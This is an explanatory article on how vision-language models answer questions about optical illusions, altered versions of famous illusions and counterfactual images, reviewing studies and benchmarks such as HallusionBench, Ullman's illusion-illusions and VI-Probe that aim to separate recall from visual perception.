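# Optical illusions, ambiguous figures and confident misperception in vision-language models

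## What an illusion is, and how a vision-language model answers questions about one

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. If it is given a photograph of a street and asked how many cars are there, it writes a number. An optical illusion is a picture or scene that looks different to people from how it measures. With an ordinary drawing of two lines, measuring them, looking at them and consulting a textbook all lead to the same answer about which is longer, so a correct answer reveals little about how the model reached it. With an illusion, these methods can lead to different answers, so researchers use illusions to investigate whether a model's answer comes from the image, from text in its training data, or from a guess.

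Psychologists had studied illusions for more than a century before anyone tested vision-language models on them. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023) described their study of four models, *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language*, as the first to bring language into research on illusions. Earlier work had found that some networks that process only images err on certain illusions much as people do.

### Targets, inducers and the gap between them

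In 1889 the German sociologist Franz Carl Müller-Lyer noticed that the angles at the ends of a line change how long it looks. In the illusion, two horizontal lines of equal length sit one above the other. The top line has fins that open outward, away from the line, and the bottom line has fins that fold back over it, as on an arrow. The top line looks longer to most people.

The two lines are the targets, the parts the question is about. The fins are the inducers, the surrounding parts that distort how the targets look. The actual feature is what anyone can measure in the image (here, equal length), and the apparent feature is how the image looks to a typical viewer (here, a longer top line). An illusion is a difference between the two, and an illusion answer names the apparent feature (here, "top") instead of the actual one.

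Not everyone in vision science accepts this definition. Rogers (2022), in *When is an illusion not an illusion?*, objects that a percept can be compared with several "realities". His best example is the checker shadow, a picture of a chequered board on which a cylinder casts a shadow. A dark square in the light and a light square in the shadow are exactly the same grey in the image, but the dark square looks much darker. Rogers argues that on a real board it would be darker, so viewers see the board correctly. Todorović (2020), in *What Are Visual Illusions?*, defends a narrower notion, on which (in Rogers's account) a figure counts as an illusion if changing the context alters how an unchanged target looks. Most tests of models use this narrower notion in practice. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, chose pairs of objects with identical pixels so that nobody could dispute the actual feature.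 This works well for lines on a screen but less well for pictures of solid objects, where a question may be about the object rather than its picture.

### Why measuring the lines does not help

Someone who measures the Müller-Lyer lines with a ruler learns that they are equal, but one still looks longer. Pylyshyn (1999), in *Is vision continuous with cognition?*, based part of a theory of vision on this persistence. If viewers inferred how the lines look from everything they knew, measuring the lines should change how they look, but it changes only what the viewers believe. Whatever produces the look must therefore work without access to that belief, so the illusion belongs to perception rather than judgement. Pylyshyn called such a process cognitively impenetrable. He claimed this only for what he called early vision, and allowed knowledge to act before it, by directing attention, and after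 it, when the viewer recognises the object.

In *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, McCauley and Henrich (2006) proposed in reply that long experience may change how strongly a person sees the illusion, even if a fact learned a minute ago cannot. The best-known evidence for this comes from studies in the 1960s that reported large differences between societies. Amir and Firestone (2025) reexamined those data in *Is visual perception WEIRD?* and judged them highly inconsistent. The two sides disagree about whether years of upbringing affect the illusion, but neither expects that measuring the lines with a ruler will make them look equal.

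A person can report that the top line looks longer even though they know it isn't. A model can write the same sentence, but it could have learned it from books.

### Three neighbouring kinds of image

An ambiguous figure is one image with two or more incompatible readings. The duck-rabbit, which first appeared in the magazine *Fliegende Blätter* in 1892, is a drawing of a head that people see alternately as a duck's and a rabbit's. Neither reading is wrong, so there is no difference between appearance and reality to score.

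The parts of an impossible figure seem to form a solid object but cannot. The psychologist Roger Shepard drew an elephant whose legs and feet do not match up, so no count of its legs fits the whole drawing.

A deceptive photograph is an unedited photograph of a real scene that viewers at first misread. A good example is a photograph of the Ames room taken through its peephole. One far corner of the room is much farther away than the other, but from the peephole the room looks rectangular, and one of two equally tall people standing in the far corners looks like a giant. The actual feature here has to be a fact about the scene, because one person does take up more space in the photograph. The image may also not contain enough information to establish the facts. Rogers points out that the empty room sends the same light to the peephole as a rectangular room would, so no seeing machine could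 tell them apart from there.

### From the picture to the next word

Vo's textbook *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a vision-language model into an image encoder, a language model, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's output. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives numbers for the path from image to language model in one example, Google's Gemma 3.

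1. **Patches.** The software cuts an image of 896 × 896 pixels into squares of 14 × 14 pixels. That makes a grid of 64 × 64, or 4,096 patches.
2. **Image encoder.** A network turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers let every patch's vector draw on the others, so the vector for the end of a line can depend on the fins beside it.
3. **Connector.** A pooling step averages neighbouring vectors until 16 × 16 remain, and a linear map brings these 256 vectors to the width that the language model uses.
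4. **Image tokens.** The 256 vectors go into the language model's input along with the vectors for the words of the question.
5. **Language model.** It computes a probability for every possible next word (strictly, for every token, a word or piece of a word).

Each image token in this example stands for a square 56 pixels wide. A 500-pixel line crosses about nine such squares, and a line 10% longer crosses about ten. Later layers have to recover the line's length from vectors that describe where it runs and where it stops, because the design doesn't store length as a number. A model may fail at this for reasons unrelated to illusions.

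Other models vary the scheme. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a connector that is a small network merging each 2 × 2 block of vectors into one image token. The model also feeds vectors from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) notes that most models start from a separately trained encoder, that Kimi K3's developers trained one from scratch together with the language model, and that some models have no separate encoder.

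Write $v$ for the image tokens, $q$ for the question and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ for the tokens of the answer. The model then defines

$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid v,q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid v,q,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Suppose the question asks for "top", "bottom" or "same", and the model assigns these words probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 (invented figures). The software either picks the most probable word or samples one at random according to these probabilities. With random sampling, the same image and question can produce different answers on different runs, which is why Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, gave the models every combination of image and wording 16 times.

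The formula contains both $v$ and $q$, and the weights that determine $p$ are learned from training data that very probably include the famous illusions. These illusions can enter the data in at least three places.

The encoder is one of them. Developers commonly train it on pictures paired with captions, so that the vector for a picture ends up near the vector for its caption. According to Brown and colleagues, SigLIP 2, the encoder the Qwen Team started from, was trained on 40 billion image–text samples. If many captions call a drawing the Müller-Lyer illusion, an encoder trained this way would tend to give similar vectors to all drawings of that type, whatever the lengths of their lines. The language model is another. It has usually been trained on a great deal of text before it receives any image tokens, and some of that text explains that the two lines are equal. Joint training adds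 a more direct route. The Qwen Team trained on web pages and whole books with their figures left in place, and a psychology textbook in that form puts the drawing next to its explanation.

### Three sources of an answer

The word "top" or "same" can thus come about in quite different ways.

The model's answer may come from a *computation on the image that resembles a human percept*, in which the fins shift the vectors that describe the lines so that the top line comes out longer. Vision scientists have no agreed explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion, but Amir and Firestone collect evidence that it occurs in other animals and in people born blind who later gain sight, and that the statistics of natural scenes are enough to capture it. A network trained on natural images might therefore acquire something similar without any text about illusions. The resemblance is between the computation's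 output and human reports, and it leaves open whether the model experiences anything.

A model's answer may come from *recall*, meaning that the model relies on what it learned about the figure in training instead of on the image it is shown. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, textbooks include both the fact that the lines are equal and the observation that the line with outward fins looks longer, and these lead to opposite answers.

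Or the answer may be a *guess or fixed preference*, such as a habit of answering "top" or choosing the first option. A language prior, the tendency to give answers that are likely as text whatever the image shows, can produce such a preference. It can also strengthen recall.

Researchers try to tell these sources apart by changing the image. A reversed illusion swaps the inducers, which reverses the apparent difference but keeps the targets equal. An altered illusion resembles the famous figure, but the textbook answer is wrong for it. A matched control omits the inducers. The table shows the answer expected from each source when the options are "top", "bottom" and "same", and includes exact measurement for comparison.

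| Source of the answer | Original illusion (equal lines, fins favour top) | Reversed illusion (equal lines, fins favour bottom) | Altered illusion (fins favour top, bottom line plainly longer) | Matched control (equal lines, no fins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact measurement | same | same | bottom | same |
| Percept-like computation | top | bottom | bottom | same |
| Recall of the fact | same | same | same | no figure to recall |
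| Recall of the appearance | top | bottom, if the model takes account of the fins | top | no figure to recall |
| Fixed preference for "top" | top | top | top | top |

The original illusion alone settles almost nothing, since every answer in its column has at least two explanations. Adding the reversed illusion deals with side preferences. Watanabe takes only the answers that name a side and computes

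$$D=\frac{n_{\text{ill}}}{n_{\text{ill}}+n_{\text{other}}},$$

where $n_{\text{ill}}$ counts answers for the side that the illusion favours and $n_{\text{other}}$ counts answers for the other side, over original and reversed images together. A model that always answers "top" picks the illusion side half the time and gets $D = 0.5$. A value well above that means that the answers follow the inducers.

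Altered illusions test whether a model is recalling the fact. *The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) found that leading models of the time often treated such images as the real illusion. The test also needs controls, because a model that calls any two lines equal would fail in the same way without recalling anything. Ullman added simplified control images for that reason, and some of Watanabe's controls have a real difference of 10%.

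Two of the rows remain hard to tell apart. A model that can find the fins and has learned the rule "outward fins look longer" answers as if it saw the illusion, in both the original and the reversed figure. Altering the illusion exposes the rule only if the model ignores the real lengths when applying it. Watanabe concedes that he cannot distinguish a human-like effect from learned descriptions of how such figures look using his data. A model may also combine these sources, or use one for the Müller-Lyer lines and another for the checker shadow.

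### "Looks longer" and "is longer"

For the original Müller-Lyer figure, the right answer to "Which line looks longer?" is "top", while the right answer to "Which line is longer?" is "same". The wording also changes what models answer. Watanabe found that in October 2026 Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 mostly gave illusion answers to the first kind of question and rarely to the second.

Published scores define success differently. If a model responds to the standard figure with only "they are the same length", Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, would mark it correct because they score against the physical fact. Zhang and colleagues would classify the answer as "no-illusion" rather than "humanlike", provided the model had also called the objects the same in an image without the illusion. Ullman would give it no point because, on real illusions, he credits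 only answers that name the illusory percept or mention that there is an illusion. He is right to refuse to call any of these answers accurate or inaccurate, because "accuracy on illusions" has no meaning until someone specifies the question and what counts as a right answer.

The checker shadow needs three versions of the question, because "Which square is darker?" can refer to the pixels, to how the picture looks, or to the paint on the board. The pixels of the two squares are equally dark, but the square outside the shadow looks darker and is painted darker.

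## Altered versions of famous illusions

Altered illusions are the basic test for recall. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal discs look unequal because small circles surround one and large circles surround the other. An altered version keeps the surrounding circles but makes one disc twice as wide as the other.

If a model still gives the textbook answer, that the discs are equal, it may be recalling the fact or failing to see the change. Suppose a model registers the change in a fraction $s$ of the altered images, and gives the textbook answer anyway in a fraction $r$ of those. Suppose also that it gives the textbook answer whenever it misses the change. The share of textbook answers is then

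$$T = (1-s) + s\,r.$$

If $T$ is 0.94, the model may detect every change but disregard 94% of them ($s=1$, $r=0.94$), or it may miss 94% of the changes and report the rest ($s=0.06$, $r=0$). Results on altered images alone cannot distinguish these cases, so a researcher needs a separate estimate of $s$. A matched control that shows the same two unequal discs without the circles provides one. Making the change larger also helps, and VI-Probe, the test set of Sun and colleagues, gives researchers fine control over such changes.

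### HallusionBench and Ullman's ten figures

*HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a broader benchmark, includes an early version of this test. It has 346 images, 181 of them edited by hand, and 1,129 yes/no questions about illusions, charts, maps, posters and other material. Seventy-two questions concern original illusions and 72 concern edited ones. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision model of October 2023, could name the famous illusions but often failed on the edited versions. LLaVA-1.5, a smaller open model, did badly on both, as would be expected of a model with poor visual perception. Across all topics, GPT-4V correctly answered 38% of the questions about edited images, compared with 80% of the easier questions.

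Guan and colleagues also tried to sort the errors by cause. If a model is right about the original image but gives the same answer to the edited one, they call the error a "language hallucination", meaning that the model relied on memory instead of the picture. If it is already wrong about the original, they call the error a "visual illusion", meaning that the model misread the image, not that it experienced an illusion in the psychologist's sense. About 22% of GPT-4V's failures were classed as language hallucinations and 46% as visual illusions, with the rest mixed or uncertain. The 22% may include errors that memory didn't cause, because a model that overlooks the edit will also repeat its answer. Versions of the illusions without inducers could show which of the two happened, but the benchmark has none.

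Ullman noticed a further problem with it. The edited illusions were included as a check on the originals, so a low score on "illusions" could come from failing at either. In December 2024 he studied altered figures in their own right, calling them "illusion-illusions". He chose ten well-known figures, including the Müller-Lyer lines, the Ebbinghaus discs, the checker shadow, the duck-rabbit and Shepard's elephant. For each he made an altered version without the trick: Müller-Lyer lines of very different lengths, a grid that really has grey blobs at its crossings, an ordinary duck, an elephant with ordinary legs. All but the elephant also had a simplified control. The questions were open-ended, such as "Which is longer, the blue line or the red line?"

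He gave credit for human-like answers, which on altered figures and controls meant reporting what a person would plainly see, so people should score close to 1 on all three kinds of image. A model that relies on recall should score well on real illusions and controls but badly on altered figures. A model that always gives the same answer, such as "the blue line", scores 1 or 0 on each figure depending on which line is longer, and should average about 0.5 over many figures.

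Of the eight models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Google's Gemini Pro did best on the real illusions, and all three treated most of the altered figures as illusions too. The results of the five smaller models (miniGPT, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP, BLIP2 and LLaVA-1.5) were closer to the flat pattern expected from guessing.

The controls did not work as planned. The three leading models also called some of them illusions, including plain images paired with questions about which block is brighter or whether some lines are crooked. This makes the controls an unreliable test of perception, since a model may perceive the blocks correctly and still call the image an illusion. But when a model does this with an image that doesn't resemble an illusion, something other than a match with a famous drawing must have prompted the answer. The question is a likely source, since people seldom ask which of two blocks is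 brighter unless there is a catch.

Ullman tested the effect of words by putting "In the following visual illusion" before each question. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro then reported all or nearly all of the altered figures as illusions, and did much worse on the controls. The pictures were the same, so the visual information available to the models was too, and $s$ in the formula had no reason to change, but $r$ went up. This is the best evidence in his study that poor perception is not the only cause of the errors. It doesn't show that they come purely from recall, because a model that accepts its user's description would make the same mistake.

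Ullman compares the result to a puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a wolf, a sheep and a cabbage across a river. Many language models of the time gave the familiar solution with several crossings even when the boat could carry all three at once. Poor image perception cannot explain errors on a written puzzle, so the comparison makes it more plausible that models also recalled familiar answers when shown the pictures. But this is an argument by analogy, and Ullman tested only ten figures, with one person scoring the free-form answers and no human participants.

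### When a model says "appears bigger" but "is the same"

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) addressed several of these weaknesses in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*. They used multiple-choice questions that asked separately about the actual feature ("Which red circle is bigger?") and the apparent one ("Which red circle appears bigger?"). Their "genuine" illusions have equal targets. Their "fake" illusions are altered so that the target that should look bigger actually is bigger, and both questions have the same answer. Every image of either kind has a control without inducers.

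They also showed 68 of the images to 52 people. They discarded the Ponzo illusion (two equal lines between converging rails) because only 28.9% of the participants saw a difference between the lines in the drawing. The final set has 28 genuine illusions, 28 fake ones and 56 controls.

GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the genuine illusions, Claude 3.5 for 61%, and people for 62.5%. The models seemed to understand the illusions about as well as people did. Shinozaki and colleagues then showed each model the fake counterparts of the images for which it had answered both questions correctly. Their percentages imply that this was 21 images for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5.

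| | Both answers right | Only the apparent feature right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, fake illusions | 3 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| GPT-4o, same targets without inducers | 11 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 2 of 21 |
| Claude 3.5, fake illusions | 0 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| Claude 3.5, same targets without inducers | 2 of 17 | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The model's typical error is to answer that the left circle appears bigger but that the two are actually the same size, which is correct for the genuine illusion but not for the fake one it was shown. The human participants answered both questions correctly on every fake illusion and every control.

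In the controls, which had no inducers, GPT-4o got 11 pairs right, up from 3, so the resemblance to a famous figure was causing many of its errors. Claude 3.5 barely improved. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest that it may have trouble recognising unusual abstract images, or may tend to call things the same.

Their results favour the second suggestion. On the controls, Claude 3.5 got the apparent feature right all 17 times. There were no inducers to indicate which circle should look bigger, so it must have detected the difference from the image itself. It then answered that the difference was not real. One possible reason is the instruction, which told the model to name the actual feature "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you". In ordinary writing, when someone contrasts the apparent sizes of two circles with their actual sizes, the circles usually turn out to be equal. If so, the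 error came from a language prior and didn't require the model to recognise any figure. The samples are small, but no other study of altered illusions from this period shows so clearly that a model could detect a difference and still answer that it wasn't real.

*IllusionBench+* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker evidence for the same idea. Most of its 1,051 images are photographs of real scenes, but 19 are "trap illusions", edited versions of classic figures. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 77% on true-or-false statements about classic illusions and 50% on statements about the traps, while people scored 100% on the traps. The human score comes from two people tested on a proportional sample of 200 images, which would contain only about four traps.

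A bigger problem is that the benchmark labels trap images as containing an illusion, so a model that correctly says a trap contains no illusion is marked wrong. Five models scored 53% on the traps, ahead of GPT-4o, and four of the five strongly tended to answer "true". Without controls for the traps, it's hard to tell what GPT-4o's 50% measures.

### Animals with an extra leg

The same test works with any fact that a model has probably memorized. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) applied it to animals, logos, flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, using neutrally worded questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" They tested five models released in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

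For the animals, they asked one model to list a hundred well-known species, then had an image generator draw each from the side and add a leg. They kept only pictures in which a person could clearly count the extra leg, which left 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They showed each model every picture in three sizes, with two wordings of the question for each size, giving 546 answers per model.

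All five models scored 100% on unmodified images of the familiar subjects. On the animals with an extra leg, they averaged 2.12%, or 58 correct answers out of 2,730. GPT-4.1 gave 52 of those correct answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave none. The usual number of legs made up 94.14% of all answers and about 96% of the errors. Random miscounting can't explain this pattern, because it would have scattered the errors over other numbers too.

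A model that always answers "four" for a mammal, regardless of the legs in the image, gets every ordinary mammal right. The perfect score on ordinary animals therefore shows that the models have learned the usual number of legs, which answering from memory requires, but not that they can count legs or would detect a fifth.

Models also do much better on original optical illusions than on altered ones. Vo and colleagues tested six figures, including the Müller-Lyer, Ebbinghaus and Ponzo illusions, each in its original form and in a form that reverses the correct answer to a yes/no question. Accuracy averaged about 78% on the originals and 24% on the altered figures. The overall average was 50.87%, but random guessing would have given about 50% on each set. The models mostly gave the textbook answer to both versions, though a model that cannot detect a small difference in length would also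 answer "equal" to both.

Several further experiments bear on the choice between recall and poor eyesight.

- **Removing the background.** Vo and colleagues cut away the parts of each image that make the subject familiar, for example by cropping an animal. Over all seven tasks, accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, and the share of usual answers fell from 75.70% to 35.12%.
- **Adding a name.** When they wrote the subject's name into the altered image, such as "Adidas" on a logo with a fourth stripe, accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points. The stripes were as visible as before.
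- **Reading the encoder.** They trained a simple classifier on the output of image encoders, and it got the leg-counting task right 95.26% of the time. The developers of the five main models do not publish their encoders, so this must concern other models.
- **Unfamiliar grids.** The seventh task used invented grids in which one cell breaks the pattern of its neighbours. Accuracy was 22.44%, and 43.45% of the answers fitted the surrounding pattern.

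Recall alone does not easily explain the errors on the grids. No text describes these grids, yet the models often answered with what the pattern implied should be in the cell. The cause of these errors can draw on a regularity in the image itself, and it may also contribute to the errors about legs and stripes.

The background experiment allows a rough estimate of how much of the error comes from missed changes and how much from recall of the familiar subject. If the models can register 38.14% of the changes, then their score of 17.05% on the full images means that they disregarded 55% of the changes they could have reported ($r = 1 - 0.1705/0.3814$). On that reading, missed changes account for 62 points of lost accuracy and recall for another 21. A cropped dog is still recognisably a dog, so recall may also lower scores on the controls, which would make the models' perception look worse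 than it is. Cropping may also make the legs easier to see, which would have the opposite effect. People under time pressure scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, so some of the changes are probably hard for anyone to spot in a hurry.

The results of these experiments are hard to explain by poor vision alone. Adding a name lowered the score, even though a name can't make a stripe harder to see unless it covers the stripe. But the headline figure of 2.12% doesn't measure recall, and people who quote it as if it did are assuming that the models could see the extra leg.

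### Retests in 2026

Newer models still missed the extra leg in April 2026. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 models on the animal pictures that month. They averaged 3.6% correct and gave the usual number of legs in 93.2% of answers. GPT-5.2 scored 4.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0%.

Alam also made the task less familiar by turning the pictures upside down and rewording the question to ask for a number of "ITEMs" without mentioning an animal. Average accuracy on the animals rose from 3.6% to 22.2%. The extra leg consists of the same pixels either way up, so a good part of the original failure came from the familiar orientation and wording. However, the new question asked for "visible" legs, which may have helped by itself. Separately, he trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and quadrupeds. Its score on the altered photographs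 rose from 0% to 34.6%, which suggests that it had been receiving usable information about the legs but not using it.

Other benchmarks have extended the test beyond legs. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), from July, compares original images with edited ones in five areas. These are its results for GPT-5:

| Area | Correct on originals | Correct on altered images | Usual answer on altered images |
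|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |
| Medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |

Counting stands out from the other tasks, and GPT-5 did better on the altered industrial images than on the originals. So GPT-5 does not always give the expected answer in place of what the image shows. Counting may differ because it is difficult, which could make a model more likely to fall back on a familiar number.

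*CounterCount* (May 2026) reports data that fit this explanation. Models were right 69% of the time when an altered picture had two of the feature being counted, but only 20% of the time when it had seven or more. On unaltered pictures, accuracy did not decline as the number rose, because the remembered answer is correct whatever the number. Models gave the usual count for 73% of altered insects and other bugs but only 9% of altered houses, perhaps because a bug has a fixed number of legs and a house can have any number of windows. Poor counting and strong expectations probably both contribute to the errors, and a single score on altered images does not separate them.

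Some models now score far higher on the full set of tasks from Vo and colleagues than the five originally tested. The best of those five, o4-mini, scored 20.25%, while a comparison of seven models by ByteDance Seed, the AI research arm of the Chinese company ByteDance, lists scores from 21.4 to 77.4. A model that scores 77.4 could still do poorly on legs, which are one of the seven tasks, but the 2025 average of 17% no longer describes the better models.

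Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, which Watanabe tested in October 2026, are the newest models with detailed results on illusions. When he removed the inducers and made one target 10% larger or lighter, Sonnet picked the right side in at least 99% of cases, with or without thinking mode. Haiku did so in 100% of cases with thinking mode and 77% without. These images are not altered illusions, because nothing in them resembles the famous figure. Watanabe did not combine a real difference with the inducers, so his data cannot show whether Sonnet would say that two plainly unequal Müller-Lyer lines are equal.

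Some of Watanabe's other controls come closer to Ullman's test, because they keep the overall shape of the figure and remove only what produces the effect. In the Kanizsa figure, for example, three discs with wedges cut out make people see a triangle that isn't drawn, and turning the wedges outward destroys the triangle. Both models still reported a triangle in 90–100% of cases when the wedges were turned outward. They also reported movement or shimmering in 94–100% of cases for two patterns he had altered to look still to people. In a preliminary check, summaries of the models' reasoning included the name of the illusion and its typical answer before the models replied.

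Missed visual detail probably does not explain at least one of these errors. In the rotating snakes illusion, rings of coloured segments seem to turn in a direction that depends on the order of the light and dark segments. When Sonnet in thinking mode gave a direction, it was the expected one 99% of the time, including on images where Watanabe had reversed the order, so it could evidently use the order of the segments. Yet when Watanabe arranged the segments so that people see no rotation, the models reported rotation in 92–100% of cases.

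## Graded changes and matched controls: separating recall from poor eyesight

Most studies of altered illusions lacked the controls needed to tell whether a model was recalling the original illusion or failing to see the change. Sun and colleagues designed VI-Probe to supply these controls on a large scale, and presented it at the computer-vision conference CVPR in June 2026. It changes each of 27 illusions by ten different amounts, pairs every image with a matched control, and asks every question in two opposite wordings. They tested 15 models released in 2025 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen Team.

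### How the test works

Eleven of the illusions concern size or length, seven concern brightness or colour, and nine concern whether lines are straight, parallel or aligned. A program draws the images, so the researchers can change one thing at a time. For the Müller-Lyer illusion, the controls show the two lines without fins, equal in the control for an original and unequal in the control for an altered illusion.

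Sun and colleagues released *VI Probe*, a dataset of 290 originals, 2,900 altered illusions (ten for each original) and a control for every one of them.

A typical question is "Are the two black lines of equal length?" For 25 of the 27 illusions the right answer on the original is "yes", so a model that says yes to everything would get nearly all the originals right. Sun and colleagues therefore also ask the reverse, whether the lines are different. Let $a^f$ and $a^r$ be the model's answers to the forward and the reversed question (1 for yes, 0 for no), and $y^f$ and $y^r$ the right answers. Over $N$ images, polarity-flip consistency (PFC) is the share of pairs in which the two answers agree with each other, and polarity-flip accuracy (PFA) is the share in which both are right:

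$$\text{PFC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a^r_i=1-a^f_i],\qquad \text{PFA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[a^f_i=y^f_i \text{ and } a^r_i=y^r_i].$$

Two further measures follow from these. "Coherent but wrong" is $\text{CbW}=\text{PFC}-\text{PFA}$, and the template fixation index is $\text{TFI}=1-\text{PFC}$. For two lines that really differ in length, the possible pairs of answers count as follows:

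| "Are they the same?" | "Are they different?" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| no | yes | consistent and right (PFA) |
| yes | no | coherent but wrong (CbW) |
| yes | yes | contradictory (TFI) |
| no | no | contradictory (TFI) |

Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5's two answers agreed 92.32% of the time but were both right only 61.24% of the time, so they were consistent but wrong in 31.08% of pairs. The small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B contradicted itself in 46.82% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. Its errors reveal little about illusions, because it could not reliably handle the question. Despite its name, the template fixation index doesn't detect memorized figures, because a model that gives the textbook answer every time, in both wordings, has an index of zero.

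In the rest of VI-Probe's results, an image counts as correct only if both answers are right. Random guessing would therefore score 25% rather than 50%.

### The illusion multiplier

Sun and colleagues' main tool for separating recall from weak vision is a ratio they call the illusion multiplier, $R$. It compares how far accuracy falls from originals to altered images with the inducers present and with the inducers removed:

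$$R=\frac{|A_{\text{original}}-A_{\text{altered}}|}{|A_{\text{original control}}-A_{\text{altered control}}|+0.001}$$

The 0.001 only prevents division by zero. With the reported accuracies in percentage points, and leaving out that small term, the calculation for three models is

$$\text{GPT-5: } \frac{91.72-4.45}{96.55-52.24}=\frac{87.27}{44.31}\approx 1.97$$

$$\text{Claude Opus 4.1: } \frac{67.93-27.55}{88.97-49.17}=\frac{40.38}{39.80}\approx 1.01$$

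$$\text{Claude Haiku 4.5: } \frac{|45.52-50.66|}{83.79-61.55}=\frac{5.14}{22.24}\approx 0.23$$

GPT-5 lost about twice as many points with the inducers as without them. Opus 4.1 lost about the same number either way. Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on the altered illusions than on the originals, but the absolute value in the formula hides this.

| Model | Original | Altered | Average of the two | Original control | Altered control | $R$ |
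|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 48.09% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 47.74% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 48.09% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.93% | 15.55% | 46.74% | 89.31% | 24.17% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.45% | 32.72% | 48.09% | 93.79% | 28.79% | 0.47 |

GPT-5, Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-8B have the same average on illusions, although GPT-5 almost always gave the textbook answer and Haiku did so less than half the time. Guessing would give 25%, although Sun and colleagues describe averages like these as near-random. Answers that don't depend on the image are a better explanation for a figure close to 50%. Suppose a model answers "equal" for the same fraction $p$ of the originals, where the targets are equal, and of the altered images, where they aren't. It scores $p$ on the originals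 and $1-p$ on the altered images, so its average is 50% whatever $p$ is. GPT-5's scores are close to what $p=0.92$ would produce, and Haiku's are close to what $p=0.46$ would produce.

In a 2026 competition that used VI-Probe images, similar averages hid the same kind of difference between two teams. Of the nine teams listed in *Beyond Shortcuts* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one averaged 60.00% and scored about 60% on both original and altered images. Another averaged 59.05% but scored 83% on originals and 35% on altered images.

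### Three diagnoses

Sun and colleagues use $R$ to sort the models by the cause of their errors.

They interpret an $R$ well above 1 as *memory override*, in which the model could have registered the change but the familiar figure triggered a memorized answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash (1.30) and GPT-5 Mini (1.24) are in this group. An $R$ near 1, as with Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 1.01), indicates *competition between perception and memory*, in which neither fully dominates. An $R$ below 1 indicates *limits of visual processing*. All the Qwen models are below 1, and removing the inducers barely changed their scores on altered images for length and orientation. For colour, the Qwen models scored about 6 points higher with the inducers than without.

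Another test supports the first diagnosis for GPT-5. Sun and colleagues removed the targets, left only the inducers, and asked the usual question. For the Ebbinghaus figure, this meant asking whether two orange circles were the same size when the picture had no orange circles. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini gave the textbook answer every time, which they could not have reached by comparing the absent circles. They may have recalled it or accepted the question's premise, but the Claude and Qwen models were asked the same question and never gave that answer.

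The Müller-Lyer version of this test is weaker because the gaps between the fins are equal. Many models, including Haiku 4.5, answered that the absent lines were equal, but they could have compared the gaps instead.

### Curves that fall when they should rise

VI-Probe applies changes at ten strengths, so Sun and colleagues can plot accuracy against the strength of the change as a dose-response curve. GPT-5's accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% at every strength, while its accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the change grew. Opus 4.1 also fell on the controls, from 70% to 20%, but rose on altered illusions from 22% to 40%. Sun and colleagues interpret GPT-5's flat curve as complete memory override and Opus's changing curve as competition.

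Sun and colleagues also had people judge some of the images and marked the strength at which viewers noticed the change about 95% of the time. Most models failed on altered illusions below that strength but did reasonably well on controls with the same change. Sun and colleagues conclude that the visual signal was sufficient and that recall caused the failures. Failures above the human threshold are better evidence, since people also miss some of the changes below it. They report that many models kept failing far above the threshold.

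The control curves are odd, however. Two bare lines should be easier to tell apart the more they differ, so accuracy should rise as the change gets stronger. Sun and colleagues describe stronger changes as if they added noise to the image, but lengthening a plain line does not.

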